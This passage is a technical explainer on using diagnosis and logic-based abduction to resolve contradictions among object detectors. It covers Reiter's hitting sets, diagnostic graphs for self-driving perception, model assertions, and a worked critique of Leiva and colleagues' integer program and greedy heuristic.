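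A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be normal. The minimal conflict sets here are {D1, D2} and {D1, D3}. D2 and D3 do not form a conflict set, because their labels can both be true.

A diagnosis is a set of components that removes the contradiction when they are all assumed to be faulty, and that has no superfluous members. Reiter proves that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal "hitting sets" of the conflict sets. A hitting set contains at least one member of every conflict set, and it is minimal if no member can be dropped. Here the diagnoses are {D1} and {D2, D3}. The set {D1, D2} also hits both conflict sets, but D2 is superfluous.

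Reiter calls the minimality requirement the principle of parsimony. It rules out declaring every detector faulty at the first contradiction but does not favour {D1} over {D2, D3}, since neither set contains the other.

The minimal diagnoses do not cover every possibility. All three labels may be wrong, for instance if the object is a building. However, D1 and D2 cannot be the only detectors with wrong labels, because D2 and D3 gave the same label, so they are either both right or both wrong. *Characterizing Diagnoses and Systems* (de Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter, 1990) makes the general point that minimal diagnoses do not adequately describe all the possible ones.

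Even computing the minimal diagnoses is easy to get wrong. *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis* (Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson) shows that Reiter's published algorithm misses some minimal diagnoses under certain conditions, and gives a corrected version with a proof.

### Narrowing down the suspects

*Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) shows how further observations help. In its example circuit, adder A1 sums the outputs of multipliers M1 and M2, and adder A2 sums those of M2 and M3. With the given inputs, every multiplier should output 6 and both adders 12, but a technician measures 10 at A1 and 12 at A2.

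The wrong value at A1 gives the conflict set {A1, M1, M2}. The correct value at A2 gives a second conflict set, {A1, A2, M1, M3}. If A1 and M1 are normal, M2 must have output 4 for A1 to read 10. If A2 and M3 are also normal, A2 should then read 10, but it reads 12. The minimal diagnoses from the two conflict sets are {A1}, {M1}, {A2, M2} and {M2, M3}.

If each component fails with a probability of 1%, A1 alone and M1 alone are the most likely diagnoses, at 48% each. The program therefore selects the output of M1 as the next measurement, because it would help distinguish between the two. If that output is 6, the correct value, the probability that A1 is the only faulty component rises to 94%.

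A team using detectors cannot probe the inside of an object in this way. It can run a fourth detector, but the result may not show which detectors are wrong. If D4 also labels the object a vehicle, the diagnoses are {D1} and {D2, D3, D4}. If D4 labels it a pedestrian, they are {D1, D4} and {D2, D3}, which are tied at two detectors each.

### When the smaller diagnosis is more likely

The simplest explanation is that D1 is wrong, because this requires only one error. De Kleer and Williams use probabilities to justify preferring diagnoses with fewer errors. They assume that components fail independently, so the probability of a diagnosis is the product of the probabilities that each component in it fails and that each of the others works.

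Suppose each detector mislabels 20% of objects, there are four equally common classes, and errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes. The table shows how likely each possibility is when D2 and D3 agree with each other and contradict D1. In the last column, D2 and D3 always make the same mistakes on the same objects.

| Wrong labels | All errors independent | D2 and D3 share all errors |
|---|---|---|
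| D1 only | 91% | 46% |
| D2 and D3 only | 8% | 46% |
| All three | 1% | 8% |

If D2 and D3 share all their errors, D3 adds no evidence, and the contradiction is effectively between two detectors. The smaller diagnosis is then no more likely than the larger one. Models often share some of their errors, so real detectors fall between this case and one where errors are independent.

Preferring the smaller diagnosis also assumes that the detectors are similarly accurate. If D1 mislabels 5% of objects while D2 and D3 each mislabel 50%, the larger diagnosis is about six times as likely as the smaller one, even with independent errors. A team does not know these error rates in a novel environment, but error detection rules can help. If the rules flag the labels from D2 and D3, that is evidence for the larger diagnosis that does not depend on counting detectors.

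De Kleer and Williams also assume that a faulty component's output is random. That may be reasonable for a broken circuit part, but a detector's mistakes follow patterns, such as repeatedly confusing snow-covered vans with buildings.

### Logic-based abduction

Consistency-based diagnosis only asks that a set of faults should not contradict the observations. Logic-based abduction asks for more, because its assumptions must also imply the observations. Given background rules T, a set H of possible assumptions and observations O, an explanation is a subset E of H such that:

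- T and E together are consistent.
- T and E together imply O.

The background rules for the three detectors might state that a detector gives the true label unless it makes a particular kind of mistake. One explanation for the contradiction is that the object is a vehicle and D1 mistakes it for a pedestrian. Another is that the object is a pedestrian and both D2 and D3 mistake it for a vehicle.

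There are usually many explanations, so abduction needs a criterion of parsimony. The weakest version only excludes explanations with superfluous assumptions. A stronger one selects the explanation with the fewest assumptions, and a third gives each assumption a weight and selects the explanation with the lowest total weight.

The number of assumptions in an explanation depends on which assumptions the rules include. In the example, the first explanation has two assumptions and the second has three. If H also contains the assumption "dust makes pedestrians look like vehicles to D2 and D3", the second explanation needs only two, the same as the first. A developer who leaves out shared causes of error therefore biases the method toward the majority.

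*The Complexity of Logic-Based Abduction* (Eiter and Gottlob, 1995) analyses how hard such problems are. For unrestricted rules in propositional logic, even deciding whether an explanation exists is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. A program may have to search through exponentially many sets of assumptions, and checking each set is itself hard. Checking is quick with Horn rules, which have the form "if a and b, then c" and allow no "or" in the conclusion. The problem is still NP-complete, however, because there may be exponentially many sets to search.

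These results concern the worst case. For one object and six detectors, there are only 64 ways to choose which labels to reject, so a computer can try them all. If each object can be treated separately, a hundred objects take a hundred times as long. But if a rule or shared limit links the objects, the choices multiply, giving 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations. Leiva and colleagues express the choice among their detectors' predictions as an integer program, a standard kind of optimisation problem for which efficient software exists.

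A program can also look for a good explanation instead of the best one. Eckroth and Josephson's *Commonsense Abductive Reasoning and Metareasoning Using Knowledge from Bayesian Networks* uses a greedy method for an agent that receives reports about the world, some of them false. The method first accepts any explanation that is the only plausible one for some report, then accepts the most decisive of the others. Accepting an explanation rules out those incompatible with it.

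Decisiveness is the gap in plausibility between the best and second-best explanations of a report, divided by the total plausibility of all its explanations. If three explanations have plausibilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the decisiveness is 0.3. If they have 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, it is only 0.05, and the program may not choose an explanation.

When a report remains unexplained, the program checks whether it set its standard of plausibility too high, accepted an incompatible explanation earlier or had too little evidence. If none of these accounts for the problem, it treats the report as noise. Eckroth and Josephson tested the method on randomly generated networks of causes and effects, where it was often more accurate than choosing the single most probable explanation of everything. Much of that advantage comes from the program being able to leave some questions unanswered.

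### How many faults a system can identify

Engineers would like to know in advance how many faults their tests can identify. To answer this, *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) borrows a model from research on computers with many processors, in which the processors test one another. A normal processor's test result is always correct, while a faulty processor's may be right or wrong.

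A system of n units is t-diagnosable if the test results always identify every faulty unit, provided that there are no more than t of them. This holds exactly when three conditions are met:

1. There are at least 2t + 1 units, so the normal ones are in the majority.
2. At least t other units test each unit.
3. For every whole number p from 0 to t − 1, any group of n − 2t + p units tests more than p units outside the group.

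The third condition ensures that the tests connect the units well enough. For example, if five processors form a ring and each tests only the next one, the system can identify one fault but not two. If each of the five tests all the others, the system can identify two.

Comparing three detectors can therefore identify at most one faulty detector, and comparing six can identify at most two. If at most one of D1, D2 and D3 is wrong, it must be D1, but the test results cannot confirm that assumption.

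After a severe shift, that limit on the number of faults is often unrealistic. On the second mixed set of the MDS-A benchmark, the recalls of the six detectors add up to about 1.4, so on average only about 1.4 of the six find and correctly label a given object. This means that four or more detectors can be right on at most about 35% of the objects (1.4/4). If a missed object counts as a fault, the guarantee for six detectors does not cover the remaining objects, which make up at least about 65% of the total.

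### Diagnostic graphs for self-driving cars

A later paper, *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022), applies these ideas to the software that a self-driving car uses to perceive its surroundings. This software consists of modules, such as a camera-based detector and another that uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Each module and each output has failure modes, such as a missed or misclassified obstacle.

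A diagnostic test checks one or more outputs and either passes or fails. For instance, it may compare the classes that the camera and lidar detectors assign to the same obstacle. The diagnostic graph connects every test to the failure modes that could make it fail. It also contains known relations, such as the rule that a module is faulty if its output is faulty.

How much a test result reveals depends on how reliable the test is. The team distinguishes three kinds of deterministic test:

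- An OR test fails exactly when at least one of the failure modes it covers is present.
- A Weak-OR test is equally reliable, except that it may pass when all the failure modes it covers are present. This allows for two classifiers that make the same mistake.
- A Weaker-OR test may pass or fail whenever any fault is present. Only a failed test is informative, because it guarantees at least one fault.

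A fourth kind, Noisy-OR, uses probabilities. If test result z depends on failure modes f₁, f₂ and so on, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent, then:

probability that the test passes = product over i of (1 − dᵢ)^fᵢ × (1 − aᵢ)^(1 − fᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the probability that the test detects failure mode i, and aᵢ is the probability of a false alarm. Suppose a test compares two detectors, with d = 0.9 and a = 0.05 for each. If one detector is wrong, the test passes with probability 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. If both are wrong, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But detectors that make the same mistake agree, so the test passes, and the probability should be higher than when only one is wrong. The Noisy-OR model therefore represents shared errors worse than the simpler Weak-OR model.

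The team tested its methods in a driving simulator on Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. The monitored part had detectors for camera, lidar and radar, and a module that fuses their results. Three tests compared each pair of these four outputs by the number, positions and classes of obstacles, for a total of 18 tests. The ten scenarios included a hidden pedestrian, an overturned truck and two turkeys on the road.

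The table compares five ways of identifying faults from the test results. The first two columns of figures give the share of correct decisions about whether each failure mode was present. The last column gives the share of cases in which the method correctly determined whether there was any fault.

| Method | All failure modes | Modules only | Any fault present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph (learned probabilities) | 93.3% | 83.0% | 76.7% |
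| GraphSAGE (a neural network on the graph) | 92.8% | 82.0% | 76.7% |
| Mark the less reliable source as faulty | 92.4% | 85.6% | 89.1% |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.1% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| Mark everything a failed test covers | 84.9% | 72.1% | 89.1% |

The factor graph identified faults best overall, but it was only slightly better than the third method, which uses only a fixed ranking. The ranking puts radar first, then the fused output, lidar and the camera. It also beat the search for the smallest set of faults, which suggests that knowing which source tends to be wrong can help more than assuming the fewest faults. The overall figures make the methods look better than they are, because most failure modes are absent most of the time. The factor graph had a precision of 85% but found only 67% of the faults.

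The simple methods are better at determining whether anything is wrong, because they raise an alarm as soon as one test fails, whereas the factor graph may treat the failed test as a false alarm.

If all 18 tests were OR tests, the system could always identify up to five faults. With Weak-OR tests this falls to three, and with Weaker-OR tests to zero, because a single fault could then leave every test passing. The search for the smallest set of faults used the Weaker-OR model in these experiments, so it was not guaranteed to identify even a single fault.

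The team also derives a statistical guarantee that holds for any of the methods. With N failure modes and m labelled examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − q:

expected mistakes ≤ average mistakes on the examples + N × √(ln(2/q) / 2m)

For 16 failure modes, 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the last term is about 0.7 mistakes. However, the bound assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as future cases. Neighbouring moments of one drive are not independent, and cases from a novel environment come from a different distribution.

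In another scenario, a deer crossed the road in front of the car, and only the radar detected it. Its disagreement with the camera triggered an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision, and the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. Over ten runs in different light and weather, the alarm came an average of 7.5 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms. But when the deer briefly left the radar's field of view, the alarm stopped because the camera and lidar both missed the deer and therefore agreed with each other.

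### Checking outputs against rules about the world

A monitor can also compare outputs with what is normally true of scenes, movement or related tasks. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan et al., 2020) introduces model assertions, which are short programs that developers write to express such rules. Each one takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score for how serious a suspected error is. One assertion projects the lidar detector's boxes onto the camera image and counts those that don't overlap any box from the camera detector. Another looks for objects that flicker in a video, such as a car detected in one frame, missed in the next and detected again in the third.

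Flickering resembles a disagreement among the three detectors, because either the middle frame is wrong or the frames before and after it both are. Usually the middle frame is wrong, since cars do not vanish for a fraction of a second. The program can then repair the output by inferring the missing box from the neighbouring frames. But if the detector mistakes a shadow for a car in most frames, this repair adds another false box.

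Kang and colleagues tested assertions on television news, driving, traffic video and heart recordings. Depending on the assertion, 88% to 100% of flagged cases were real errors. The model was highly confident in many of these errors, so a confidence threshold would have missed them. Retraining on the repaired outputs improved models by up to 46% in relative terms. The precision figures do not measure how many errors the assertions missed, and an assertion finds only the type of error its developer had in mind.

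Writing good assertions and deciding how serious each violation is takes effort, so *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) uses existing labels to learn what is normal. A developer names features such as the volume of a box or an object's speed, and the system learns how common different values are. It would then rate a car moving at 30 miles per hour as plausible, but not one moving at 300.

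The system uses the same scores to find both objects that human labellers missed and a model's false alarms. For missed objects, it looks for a model's plausible, steady tracks that have no human label, and for false alarms, it looks for implausible tracks. On two driving datasets, it found up to 75% of the errors, with up to twice the precision of hand-written assertions. In a new environment, however, the learned distributions can be out of date, just as the cue for unusual box sizes can be when a drone flies higher.

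Temporal logic expresses rules about time exactly. In an example that Antonante and colleagues take from earlier work on Timed Quality Temporal Logic, an object classified as a cyclist with a probability above 0.7 must still be classified as a cyclist, with a probability above 0.6, for the next five frames. Spatio-temporal perception logic extends such rules to the positions and overlaps of bounding boxes. A violation shows that some frame is suspect but not which one.

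In a second version of their diagnostic graph, Antonante and colleagues included tests that compare successive moments. The factor graph's accuracy barely changed, from 93.3% to 93.6%, but the best precision for outputs rose from around 90% to 97%. These tests don't work on MDS-A, which consists of single pictures.

A contradiction can also be evidence that the input is unusual. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning* (Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier, 2024) combines neural networks with rules about the training data. For traffic signs, separate networks might recognise the type, the colour and the shape. If their outputs describe a blue, round stop sign, the system flags the image as unlike the training data, without identifying which network is wrong. The method improved detection of such images on several datasets. It needs rules that link the networks' outputs, and it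 misses an unfamiliar image if the predicted attributes satisfy those rules.

In *Robust Learning Through Cross-Task Consistency*, Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2020) compare predictions for different tasks on the same image. For example, the orientation of surfaces can be predicted directly by a network or calculated from predicted depth, and the two results agree if both predictions are correct. The team trained networks to reduce such differences and used the remaining ones as a warning score. This score correlated with the true error at 0.67. It also separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones with an area under the curve of 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The method works for tasks with a known geometric relation, which the class labels of separate detectors lack.

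*Neurosymbolic Visual Reasoning for Ambiguity Resolution* (Brody, 2025) describes a more recent system that uses contradictions to choose between two labels. The system uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well any text describes an image. If the scores of the two best labels are close, the system runs two logical reasoners, each assuming a different label is correct. It then queries CLIP about related features and shifts confidence away from the label that leads to more contradictions.

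In Brody's example, CLIP gives an image a score of 0.5 for "train" and 0.4 for "model train". The rules connect smoke with real trains and plastic with models. CLIP detects plastic but no smoke, so assuming a real train leads to one contradiction, while assuming a model train leads to none. The paper gives adjusted scores of 0.39 for "train" and 0.51 for "model train". Its formula yields 0.28 and 0.62, but "model train" has the higher score in both cases.

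The system distinguished real objects from artificial ones better than CLIP alone on two datasets, but only with well-chosen rules. Performance fell with a large collection of improvised rules and improved when the system used only a subset selected on labelled images. Even the true rule that every scene is either indoors or outdoors lowered accuracy, because CLIP often gave low scores to both. The same model also supplies the labels and the evidence for checking them, so one mistake about an image can affect both.

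### Abductive learning and abductive reflection

Abductive learning uses contradictions to train models, whereas the methods described so far check models that are already trained. In *Bridging Machine Learning and Logical Reasoning by Abductive Learning* (2019), Dai, Xu and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten equations using only whole equations marked as correct or incorrect, without labels for the individual symbols.

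Suppose the network reads a correct equation as 2 + 3 = 6. This breaks the rules of arithmetic, so the network must have misread at least one symbol. Abduction looks for a small revision that makes the equation true, such as 3 + 3 = 6, 2 + 4 = 6 or 2 + 3 = 5. The program picks one, trains the network with the revised symbols as labels, and then repeats the process.

Each revision changes one digit, so the program cannot choose between them by preferring the fewest changes. Other equations can help, because a handwritten shape that the network reads as 3 may make sense as a 4 in many of them. But if the program picks the wrong revision too often, it trains the network on false labels, much as self-training does.

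Abductive reflection, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, corrects a model's outputs while the model is in use. It is the method behind the Sudoku solver described earlier, whose network marks the doubtful parts of its own answer. According to Shakarian, the system uses the network's internal activity to spot likely errors quickly and trigger abduction. Because the network predicts which symbols are faulty, the solver can skip most of the search through possible sets of faults. However, the method then relies on a learned guess, which may be wrong, instead of the full list of diagnoses.

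Abductive reflection also needs rules that determine most of the answer. In Sudoku, the remaining digits often leave only one possible value for an empty cell. In an aerial image, knowing that an object is not a pedestrian still leaves three possible classes, and the surrounding objects are rarely enough to identify the correct one.

### Reasoning shortcuts

A model can satisfy every rule and still have learned the wrong concepts. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. Suppose a network learns to recognise pedestrians and red lights only from examples of when a car should stop, together with the rule that it must stop for either one. If the network calls every pedestrian a red light and every red light a pedestrian, its decisions to stop are still correct. The mistake becomes visible only when another rule treats the two differently, for example by letting an ambulance pass a red light.

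The rule that an object has exactly one class is especially weak in this respect, because it treats all classes alike. The four classes of MDS-A can be renamed in 24 ways, and labels that satisfy the rule still satisfy it after any renaming. Consistency with this rule alone therefore cannot show which class is which. That information has to come from labelled data or from rules that distinguish the classes, such as one about the typical size of a pedestrian.

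Pre-trained detectors learned the names of their classes from labelled images, so a complete swap is unlikely, but a partial one is easier to imagine. If all six detectors label snow-covered vans as construction, their outputs are consistent and there is no contradiction to diagnose, even though all of those labels are wrong.

Shortcuts are more dangerous when a system learns from its own corrections, as in abductive learning, because each round of training can strengthen the wrong concept. Leiva and colleagues' method does not change the detectors, so a consistent but wrong set of labels for one image does not affect how the detectors label the next.

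## Selecting a consistent set of predictions by abduction

After the error detection rules have flagged each detector's doubtful predictions, the remaining predictions can still contradict one another. In the 2025 paper, published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, Leiva and colleagues treat the choice among them as an abduction problem. Each assumption is that one detector's predictions for one class can be trusted, such as the fog detector's predictions of vehicles.

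### Observations, assumptions and rules

The observations are the detectors' outputs, written as facts of the form f_i(ω) = c, meaning that detector i labels object ω as c. An assumption has the form accept(i, c), which Leiva and colleagues explain in a poster on the method as trusting model i for class c. Six detectors and four classes give 24 possible assumptions. A hypothesis H is any subset of them, so there are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, hypotheses.

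Three kinds of rule connect the observations and assumptions to the final labels. Each detector's error detection rules now take this form:

error(i, c, ω) ← f_i(ω) = c ∧ cue(ω)

The assignment rule gives an object a label if an accepted detector predicts it and no error rule flags that prediction:

assign(c, ω) ← f_i(ω) = c ∧ accept(i, c) ∧ ¬error(i, c, ω)

The integrity constraints state that an object with one label cannot also have another:

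¬assign(c′, ω) ← assign(c, ω)

A prediction from one detector is enough to give an object a label. The system might accept the fog detector's vehicle predictions and the dust detector's pedestrian predictions. If the fog detector then labels an object a vehicle, the dust detector labels it a pedestrian, and neither prediction is flagged, the object gets both labels, which violates a constraint.

Accepting or rejecting a whole class at a time can catch a systematic mistake. Suppose the dust detector labels 50 trees as vehicles and also finds 10 real vehicles that no other detector finds. The other detectors label those 50 trees as nature, along with 100 trees that the dust detector misses. The system can keep either the 150 nature labels or the dust detector's 60 vehicle labels, but keeping both would be a contradiction. If it keeps the larger set, it rejects all 60 vehicle labels, which removes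 the 50 mistakes but also loses the 10 real vehicles.

### Why the method maximises labels

The system looks for the hypothesis that assigns the most labels while keeping contradiction within a budget:

maximise Pred(H) subject to Inc(H) ≤ δ

Pred(H) is the number of labels that H assigns, counting each object-label pair once. Inc(H) is the normalised number of integrity constraints that H violates, and the inconsistency budget δ lies between 0 and 1. The paper also requires the rest of the logic program to be consistent, which it always is, because only the integrity constraints can forbid a label.

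Abduction usually favours small explanations. Leiva and colleagues give three reasons for preferring a large set of labels here:

- The detectors are presumably well trained, so a good hypothesis should suspect few errors.
- The aim is generally to achieve high recall.
- The assignment rule limits the damage from accepting too much, because every label still needs at least one detector that predicts it without a flag.

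The first reason is weak in a novel environment. On the second mixed set of MDS-A, more than half of every detector's predictions are wrong, so a hypothesis with few suspected errors is probably false. Maximising the number of labels also differs from minimising suspected errors. If five detectors label an object a vehicle and one labels it a pedestrian, either label adds one to Pred(H), but choosing "pedestrian" implies five wrong predictions instead of one.

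The second reason holds only to the extent that the additional labels are correct. The third relies on requiring a single unflagged prediction, which is easy to meet when any of six detectors can supply one. A false label passes if one detector predicts it and that detector's rules miss the error.

### The integer program

To find the best hypothesis exactly, the team writes the problem as an integer program, in which every variable is 0 or 1:

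- A(c, ω) is 1 if object ω receives the label c.
- Con(ω, c, c′) is 1 if ω receives both c and c′.
- Elim(f, c) is 1 if the program rejects detector f's predictions of class c. It is the opposite of accept(f, c).
- X(ω, f, c) is 1 if the program uses detector f's label c for object ω.

There is also a constant, pred(f, c, ω), which is 1 if detector f gives ω the label c and that label has survived the error rules. The program maximises the sum of all A(c, ω) under six constraints:

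1. X(ω, f, c) ≤ 1 − Elim(f, c). If the program rejects a detector's class, it cannot use any of that detector's predictions of the class.
2. X(ω, f, c) × pred(f, c, ω) ≤ A(c, ω). If the program uses a prediction, the object must receive the predicted label.
3. A(c, ω) ≤ the sum over all detectors of X(ω, f, c) × pred(f, c, ω). An object can receive a label only if the program uses at least one prediction of it.
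4. A(c, ω) + A(c′, ω) − 1 ≤ Con(ω, c, c′). If an object receives two labels that exclude each other, the program must count a conflict.
5. The sum over all classes of A(c, ω) ≥ 1. Every object must receive at least one label.
6. The sum of all Con(ω, c, c′) ≤ δ. The number of conflicts must stay within the budget.

The fifth constraint is an addition to the abduction problem stated above, and it changes the role of the objective. If the budget allows no conflicts, every object must have exactly one label, so all permitted solutions contain the same number of labels and there is nothing left to maximise. If the budget allows conflicts, a solution can score higher only by giving some objects a second, contradictory label.

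The constraint also forces the program to keep a false alarm if one detector draws a box on empty ground and its rules do not flag the prediction, because no other label contradicts it.

### A worked example

The table describes an invented image with four objects. Each entry gives the detector's label and confidence score, and a dash means the detector missed the object. Object 2 is a van covered in snow.

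| Object | Fog detector | Dust detector | Rain detector | True class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | vehicle, 0.90 | vehicle, 0.70 | vehicle, 0.80 | vehicle |
| 2 | vehicle, 0.65 | construction, 0.80 | construction, 0.75 | vehicle |
| 3 | – | – | pedestrian, 0.60 | pedestrian |
| 4 | vehicle, 0.70 | pedestrian, 0.85 | – | pedestrian |

Suppose the dust and rain detectors each have an error rule that flags a "construction" label when its box is unusually small. The van is much smaller than a building, so the rules flag both "construction" labels, and object 2 keeps only the fog detector's label, "vehicle". The only remaining contradiction is on object 4, where neither the fog detector's "vehicle" nor the dust detector's "pedestrian" is flagged.

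Assume first that the budget allows no conflicts and that the system accepts or rejects whole classes, as the assignment rule requires. The system must accept the fog detector's vehicles, because object 2 has no other label left, and the rain detector's pedestrians, because of object 3. Accepting the fog detector's vehicles makes object 4 a vehicle, so the system must reject the dust detector's pedestrians. Objects 1 to 4 are then labeled vehicle, vehicle, pedestrian and vehicle.

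The label for object 4 is wrong. Abduction selected it after accepting the fog detector's vehicle labels because of the van on object 2. But needing a detector's label for one object is only weak evidence that the detector is right about another.

Now suppose the budget allows one conflict. The system can then accept all five labels, including both "vehicle" and "pedestrian" for object 4. A separate step, the tie-breaker, keeps the label with the highest confidence score for each object. For object 4 it chooses "pedestrian" (0.85) over "vehicle" (0.70), so all four final labels are correct.

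The tie-breaker worked here because the more confident detector was right. After a shift, though, a score of 0.85 from one detector may not mean the same as 0.85 from another.

### What ε and δ control

The recall limit ε takes effect before abduction begins. A higher ε makes the error rules flag more predictions, and Leiva and colleagues report in the 2026 paper that the size of this increase differs between detectors.

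In the example, a lower ε might leave the rain detector's construction label on object 2, the van, unflagged. With no conflicts allowed, the system could then reject the fog detector's vehicle labels and label the van as construction. This solution and the one that labels the van as a vehicle have four labels each, so they score equally on the objective. A higher ε might flag the fog detector's "vehicle" label on the van as well. The van would then have no labels left, so the fifth constraint could not hold, whatever the budget, and the program would have no solution for any object in the image. A working system presumably removes such objects first.

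The budget δ controls how much contradiction remains among the predictions that pass the error rules. Raising δ shifts the choice between contradictory labels from abduction to the tie-breaker. If δ is so high that the limit never matters, abduction has no effect, and the system gives each object the unflagged label with the highest confidence.

The size of the budget differs between the two papers. The definition of Inc(H) in the 2025 paper calls for a normalised number, but the sixth constraint compares δ with a raw count. A conflict counts as 1, so no value below 1 permits any conflicts, and a value of 1 permits a single one among all the objects. The 2026 paper instead prints the constraint as:

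number of conflicts ≤ δ × number of labels assigned

In the example, keeping both labels on object 4 creates one conflict among five labels. The newer constraint therefore allows it when δ is at least 0.2, while the older one requires δ = 1.

The difference grows with the number of objects. Suppose 1,000 objects each have two contradictory labels that passed the error rules. With δ = 0.2, the older constraint lets no object keep both labels. The newer one lets 250 objects keep both, because 250 conflicts among 1,250 labels is a proportion of 0.2. With δ = 0.5, all 1,000 objects can keep both labels.

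### What the printed equations allow

The integer program does not fully match the assignment rule, under which accepting a detector for a class means using all its unflagged predictions of that class. The first constraint forces X to be 0 if the program rejects the class, but allows X to be either 0 or 1 if the program accepts it. As printed, the program can therefore drop one prediction without rejecting the rest of the class.

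In the worked example, the program can accept the fog detector's vehicles while setting X to 1 for its "vehicle" on object 2 and to 0 for its "vehicle" on object 4. This makes object 4 a pedestrian and satisfies all six constraints. Labelling object 4 a vehicle also satisfies them. Both solutions contain four labels, so they have the same score under the objective, and which one the solver returns depends on how it searches. Under the assignment rule, "vehicle" was the only possible label for object 4.

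On this reading, acceptance doesn't affect the result. Rejecting a class only removes options, so the solver can accept everything and then choose a label for each object separately. If the budget allows no conflicts, the program can give each object any one of its unflagged labels. In the earlier example of the 50 trees, it could label some of them nature and others vehicles. It would keep the dust detector's 10 real vehicles but would no longer trace the 50 mistakes to one source.

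Adding the constraint X(ω, f, c) ≥ 1 − Elim(f, c) would restore the requirement that accepted predictions be used. The program might then often have no solution, because every object needs a label. If no conflicts were allowed, it would have to accept the dust detector's vehicle predictions to label the 10 real vehicles, and at least some nature predictions to label the 100 other trees. If the same detectors also labelled the 50 disputed trees, contradictions would be unavoidable. Also dropping the fifth constraint would avoid this but leave some objects unlabelled.

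The published experiments give conflicting evidence about whether the software uses a raw count. In the 2025 paper, removing the tie-breaker did not change the integer program's scores on any of the 15 test sets. That fits a raw count, because any δ below 1 would then leave one label per object, and the tie-breaker would have no effect. But the paper also reports that the program did best on the first mixed set with δ between 0.1 and 0.3. With a raw count, every value below 1 should have given the same result.

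Leiva and colleagues suggest that the program reached consistent solutions mainly by rejecting unreliable combinations of detector and class, and so may not have needed the conflict budget. If δ is a share of the labels, the printed objective makes this unlikely, because adding an object's second unflagged label would have raised the score whenever the budget had room. Neither version of the budget explains both findings on its own.

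### The greedy heuristic

The team also offers a faster method, called heuristic search, which builds up a set of labels step by step:

1. It starts with an empty set and takes the first combination of detector and class, such as the fog detector's vehicles.
2. For each value of ε on a list, it collects the predictions of that combination that the error rules do not flag.
3. It checks what would happen if it added each collection to the set, and discards any collection that would push inconsistency above δ.
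4. Of the remaining collections, it adds the one that makes the set largest, provided that the set grows at all. It then moves on to the next combination and never returns to an earlier one.

A lower ε usually leaves more predictions unflagged, so the heuristic tends to choose the lowest ε that the budget allows. The error rules therefore remove many predictions only when keeping them would cause too many contradictions. The integer program instead treats the flags as fixed inputs.

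The result depends on the order in which the heuristic goes through the combinations. In the worked example, with no conflicts allowed and a single value of ε, if the fog detector comes first, the heuristic accepts its "vehicle" predictions for objects 1, 2 and 4. It then rejects the dust detector's "pedestrian" prediction for object 4 and later adds the rain detector's "pedestrian" prediction for object 3, so all four objects have a label.

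If the dust detector comes first, object 4 is labeled a pedestrian. The fog detector's vehicle labels contradict this, so the heuristic rejects all of them, including the only unflagged label for the van. Objects 1, 3 and 4 then have correct labels, but object 2, the van, has none. The heuristic allows this because, unlike the integer program, it does not require every object to have a label. Another value of ε could give the van a label if its rules flagged the fog detector's label for object 4 but not the one for object 2.

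The order in which the heuristic considers the detectors can matter even if the full set of labels would fit the budget. Suppose the budget allows one conflict per five labels, and the heuristic considers the fog detector first and the dust detector second. Adding the dust detector's "pedestrian" would give the set one conflict among four labels, or 25%, so the heuristic rejects it. The rain detector's "pedestrian" then brings the set to four labels. The rejected label would now fit, since the set would have one conflict among five labels, but the heuristic does not reconsider it. If the rain detector had come before the dust detector, the heuristic would have kept all five.

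Leiva and colleagues give a running time proportional to the number of detectors × classes × values of ε. With six detectors, four classes and the 11 values in their experiments, the heuristic checks 264 collections. This bound counts only the checks, but each check has to go through predictions, so the total time also depends on the number of objects.

The number of variables and constraints in the integer program is proportional to objects × detectors × classes. With 6,700 objects, six detectors and four classes, there are 160,800 X variables alone. Integer programs are NP-hard, so no known method solves all of them quickly. These may be much easier, because most constraints concern only one object. If the solver can drop single predictions, as the printed equations allow, it does not need a search. It can give each object one label and then use the budget for the extra labels that cause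 the fewest conflicts.

For their 2026 paper, Leiva and colleagues timed both methods on a server without a graphics processor, using test sets of about 1,300 to 6,700 detected objects. The heuristic took 1.9 to 19.7 seconds per test set, and the integer program took 264 to 349 seconds. The heuristic took 1.4 to 3.0 milliseconds per object, so its total time grew roughly in line with the number of objects. The integer program's total time varied proportionally much less, which the team attributes to the fixed time needed to set up the solver.

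### Comparison with voting

A plurality vote gives each object the most common label among the detectors that find it. The version in the 2026 paper breaks ties by confidence. A quorum vote first discards any object that isn't found by more than half of all detectors, so with three detectors, at least two must find it. The paper also tests a strict vote, which counts each detector that misses an object as a vote for "no detection".

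The table applies several methods to the worked example. The abduction rows accept or reject whole classes.

| Method | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 | Object 4 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality vote | vehicle | construction | pedestrian | pedestrian | 3 |
| Quorum vote | vehicle | construction | – | pedestrian | 2 |
| Abduction, no conflicts allowed | vehicle | vehicle | pedestrian | vehicle | 3 |
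| Abduction, one conflict allowed, then tie-breaker | vehicle | vehicle | pedestrian | pedestrian | 4 |
| Plurality vote on unflagged predictions | vehicle | vehicle | pedestrian | pedestrian | 4 |

The quorum vote discards the pedestrian that only the rain detector found. The method is meant to avoid this kind of loss, and both forms of abduction keep the pedestrian. An ordinary plurality vote also keeps it, so avoiding the loss does not require abduction.

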